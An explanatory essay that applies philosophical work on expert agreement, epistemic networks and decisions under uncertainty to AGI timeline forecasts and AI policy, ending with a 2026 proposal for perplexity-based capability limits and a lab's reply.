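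Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. For example, people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If several sensible people trust a forecaster, you have some reason to trust her too.

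Suppose the minister can't tell whether a forecaster is good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. She thinks the two are equally likely, so when he predicts AGI before 2035, her confidence that it will arrive before then rises from 50% to 70%. She then learns that an official has adopted the prediction. The official knows nothing about AI, but he has worked with many forecasters, and he follows 80% of the good ones and 20% of the useless ones. The chance that this forecaster is good is now 80%, and her confidence in the prediction rises to 82%.

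Goldman's formula gives the same answer. As far as the minister can tell, the official is about twice as likely to repeat a correct forecast (59%) as a wrong one (30%), so he isn't a non-discriminating reflector. The two philosophers may therefore disagree more about how common such reflectors are than about the arithmetic. A second official who simply trusted the first would still add no evidence.

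In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued that an expert's agreement can count even when her belief depends completely on a colleague's. For it to count, she has to assess the colleague's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare his claim with what she already knows. If she merely repeats what he says, her agreement adds nothing, but Lackey thinks that someone who does this isn't his intellectual equal in the first place.

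Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, agrees that checking a source can add evidence, but thinks that competent people who depend on the same method can still count as one person. In his example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time. Dawn uses an equally reliable rule based on head movements. Everyone applies their rule perfectly. Dawn says that one chicken is female, and the millions say it's male. An outsider should think the two sexes about equally likely, because once you know what one person in the crowd concluded, you know what the rest will conclude. Barnett proposes that agreement adds evidence only to the extent that you couldn't have predicted it.

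Forecasts that extend METR's time-horizon trend can agree because they share assumptions. If ten analysts use the same data, doubling time and threshold for AGI, they will all get the same year, and a policymaker can't find out whether the threshold is sensible by checking their arithmetic. If the analysts chose their own thresholds and still got similar years, their agreement would be stronger evidence.

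### Should the officials' 2032 count?

IST's survey of US national security practitioners is a useful test case. The practitioners' median date of 2032 matched the AI Futures Project's model, and IST took this as a sign that quite different groups could foresee the same leap.

On Goldman's view, IST's conclusion depends on whether the practitioners would have given a later date if the model's evidence had been misleading. Some probably would have, such as those who distrusted the companies and the one who had seen models fail in national security work. But IST didn't report what respondents had read, so nobody can tell how many simply adopted a forecaster's date.

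Coady's reply might help IST, because people who have spent a decade in government may be good judges of experts. But many respondents said the government lacked the technical expertise to evaluate what it was told about AI. Lackey would want to know whether the respondents had examined the forecasts they relied on, but that isn't in the published results.

By Barnett's test, the agreement deserves some weight. Someone who knew only the AI Futures model's date couldn't have confidently predicted the practitioners' date of 2032, since LEAP's experts, who could have read the same model, gave a median of 2050. But 2032 would have been less surprising to someone who also knew that most of the practitioners worked on AI and that many had joined the survey through colleagues.

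Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks that looking at whether individuals are independent is the wrong approach. Scientists who share out the work and criticise each other's conclusions depend on one another heavily, and their joint view can be better for it. Conversely, two people who have never met may make the same mistake because they reason in the same way. Miller asks instead whether shared knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus, and says that three conditions make this more likely:

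- The people involved accept the same standards of evidence and basic concepts.
- Several kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree come from varied backgrounds and have different interests.

His example of a failed consensus is the belief, held for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess stomach acid causes ulcers. Three separate influences favored this wrong answer: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from treating a chronic illness than they would from a one-off cure.

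The agreement on 2032 does poorly on the first condition because some practitioners rejected the term AGI altogether, and the Metaculus forecast that IST also cited used an easier definition. On the second, several kinds of evidence support rapid progress, including test results, researchers' own experience with the models and spending on computing, but the respondent who saw models fail had evidence against it. The agreement does worst on the third condition because the sample was mostly people with careers in the US government, many of whom knew one another.

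The survey should probably make a minister slightly more confident in the 2032 date, but by much less than if 111 people had worked it out separately. Miller stresses that a consensus that fails these conditions may still be true, because the reasons behind it can be good even when the agreement adds nothing to them.

### Would a less connected field do better?

If dependence makes agreement less informative, that may be a reason for AI researchers to talk to each other less. Zollman (2007) gave this idea some support, using simulations of a model from economics in which scientists choose between two methods.

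In Zollman's model, scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. They all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Once everyone has given up on the new method, nobody learns anything more about it, so a few unlucky early results can make a fully connected community abandon it for good, even if it is better. In a sparser network, bad results spread more slowly, so someone is more likely to keep testing the new method until its results improve. Zollman found that less connected communities were more reliable in some circumstances, but took longer to reach the right answer.

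Suppose, for example, that the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Six labs each try the new method once, and a lab gives up on it if it has seen more failures than successes. If every lab sees all six results, there's an 18% chance that they all give up. If the labs work in three pairs and share results only within each pair, that chance falls to 0.4%. But there's a 41% chance that at least one pair drops the better method for now, even though another pair may already have good results.

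*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that fewer connections help only in a narrow range of cases, where learning is hard because the community is small, the two methods are nearly equal or each scientist collects little data. Outside that range, fewer connections mainly slow people down. In the example of the six labs, if each lab ran 20 trials instead of one, the chance that a fully connected group would give up after the first round would fall from 18% to about 1%. With 100 trials each, it would be less than one in a million. Nobody knows which case a real research field is in, so Rosenstock and colleagues advise against using the model to justify cutting communication.

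Zollman's model also fits AI forecasting poorly. In the model, scientists stop getting evidence about a method when they stop believing in it. Forecasters who think AGI is far off still see every new AI system the labs release, so a mistaken consensus about dates doesn't keep them from seeing evidence against it.

The model fits choices about what to research better. If funders and labs all lose interest in an approach to AI safety after a few disappointing results, perhaps nobody will collect the evidence that would have revived it. Yann LeCun's complaint that Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench" is about this kind of risk. Results in safety research are probably also sparse and hard to interpret, so the field might fall within the narrow range where fewer connections help.

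A community can keep some variety without stopping people from talking. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), stubborn scientists serve the same purpose as limited information, because they continue with an approach after others have given up on it. Combining the two is worse than having either alone, since the community may then never agree. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups did well when members saw one another's solutions only every third round. Members explored on their own in between, then copied whatever had worked.

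Experts can also report an independent opinion without ignoring their colleagues. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* compares this to a doctor giving a second opinion. She sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, though she may consider that diagnosis when deciding what she believes. An adviser on AI could likewise give a minister both her independent impression and her final estimate. Dellsén argues that agreement between experts who report independent opinions is a better guide to the truth, even if each expert would be more accurate after listening to the others.

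### Acting on the shared estimate

People who want governments to plan for early AGI can accept that many forecasts come from a few sources. Those sources include the people who see the most capable models months before anyone else, so an official who copies them may do better than one who works alone with worse information. Outsiders' more cautious forecasts have also been less accurate so far. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress by even more than the experts did. The forecast Ursula von der Leyen borrowed also turned out to be more accurate than the date it replaced.

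Waiting for independent confirmation also carries risk. Suppose AGI has an 8% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, a ministry needs two years to prepare, and an independent review would take another two. Starting now leaves a 16% chance that AGI arrives before the ministry is ready, and waiting for the review raises that chance to 32%. The review is worth the extra risk only if it could change what the ministry does and if preparing unnecessarily would be expensive.

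The weak point in this argument is that the best-informed people often have the most at stake. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't mean that lab leaders' AI timelines are too short, but a minister can't tell how much to adjust for their interests just by counting how many of them agree.

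### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers can estimate risk by counting similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of AGI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using well-tested physics, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they see little reason for governments to defer to it.

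A forecaster's record doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to very rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% was exactly right, there was a 37% chance of that result. If 0.1% was right, there was a 90% chance. A hundred questions would therefore barely distinguish between two forecasters whose estimates differ tenfold. The huge spread in reviewers' estimates after they read Joseph Carlsmith's report also supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

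They also object on political grounds that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open models, should be able to give reasons those people could be expected to accept. "Experts feel that the risk is 10%" isn't much of a reason if other experts feel that it's close to zero.

Some of this applies less to timelines. Goldman thinks that past records may be the best evidence an outsider has, and points out that anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year can also be checked, and those who make them are building up a record. However, Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, separate what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it,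 and they expect adoption to take decades. Someone could have a perfect record of predicting AI test scores and still be wrong about how soon AI will change the economy.

Officials can't entirely avoid judging probabilities, though. A government that does nothing about a risk is treating it as small or as too expensive to reduce, even if nobody estimates its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, because these are worthwhile even if you can't say how likely the danger is.

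In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world, but they agreed that strong AGI, if built soon, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more transparent and that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing. Because their forecasts were so different, a shared timeline can't explain their agreement on policy.

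### Policies for more than one timeline

The joint article suggests a third position, looking for policies that work reasonably well no matter when AGI arrives. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this, where people can't agree on the probabilities. The total costs in the table are invented, and they include both the policy itself and any harm it fails to prevent.

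| Policy | Cost if AGI arrives early | Cost if AGI arrives late | Most it could cost beyond the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Impose strict limits now | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Build testing capacity and agree in advance when to impose limits | 45 | 5 | 15 |

Whenever AGI arrives, one of the other two options would have cost less than building capacity, but not by much. On average, building capacity costs less than either of them if the chance of early AGI is between about 8% and 79%. A minister could choose it without deciding whether a lab leader or a sceptical economist was right, or how many independent forecasters a panel was equivalent to.

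However, this result depends on having enough warning to impose the limits in time. If rapid progress raised the cost of building capacity from 45 to 90 when AGI arrives early, building capacity would have the lowest expected cost only if the probability of early AGI were between about 33% and 48%. The minister would then need a fairly precise probability. People who expect a sudden acceleration in AI research therefore have a good reason to prefer strict limits now. Sceptics could reply that the estimated cost of strict limits is no more reliable than the forecasts, and that the limits may be hard to repeal.

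### When agreement is useful in itself

Shared beliefs can also help people act together. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to slow down. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Each should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. If both publicly say that the danger is serious, each may become more confident that the other would keep to a deal. Two labs that took their estimates from the same report could cooperate just as well as two that reached their views independently, though if the report was wrong, they would be slowing down unnecessarily.

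On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

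They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A limit would presumably stop labs from going below a certain perplexity without approval.

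Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for doing tasks well. Such training can make a model much better at those tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

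Limiting the computing power that labs use for training has problems too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, but Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Miller's first condition, that people share standards of evidence, matters here because the two companies can't enforce a limit until they agree on how to tell when someone has crossed it, even if they hold similar beliefs about the danger. A combination of measures, such as perplexity, computing power and performance on long tasks, would be harder to game than any one of them, but the companies would then have to agree on how much each should count.
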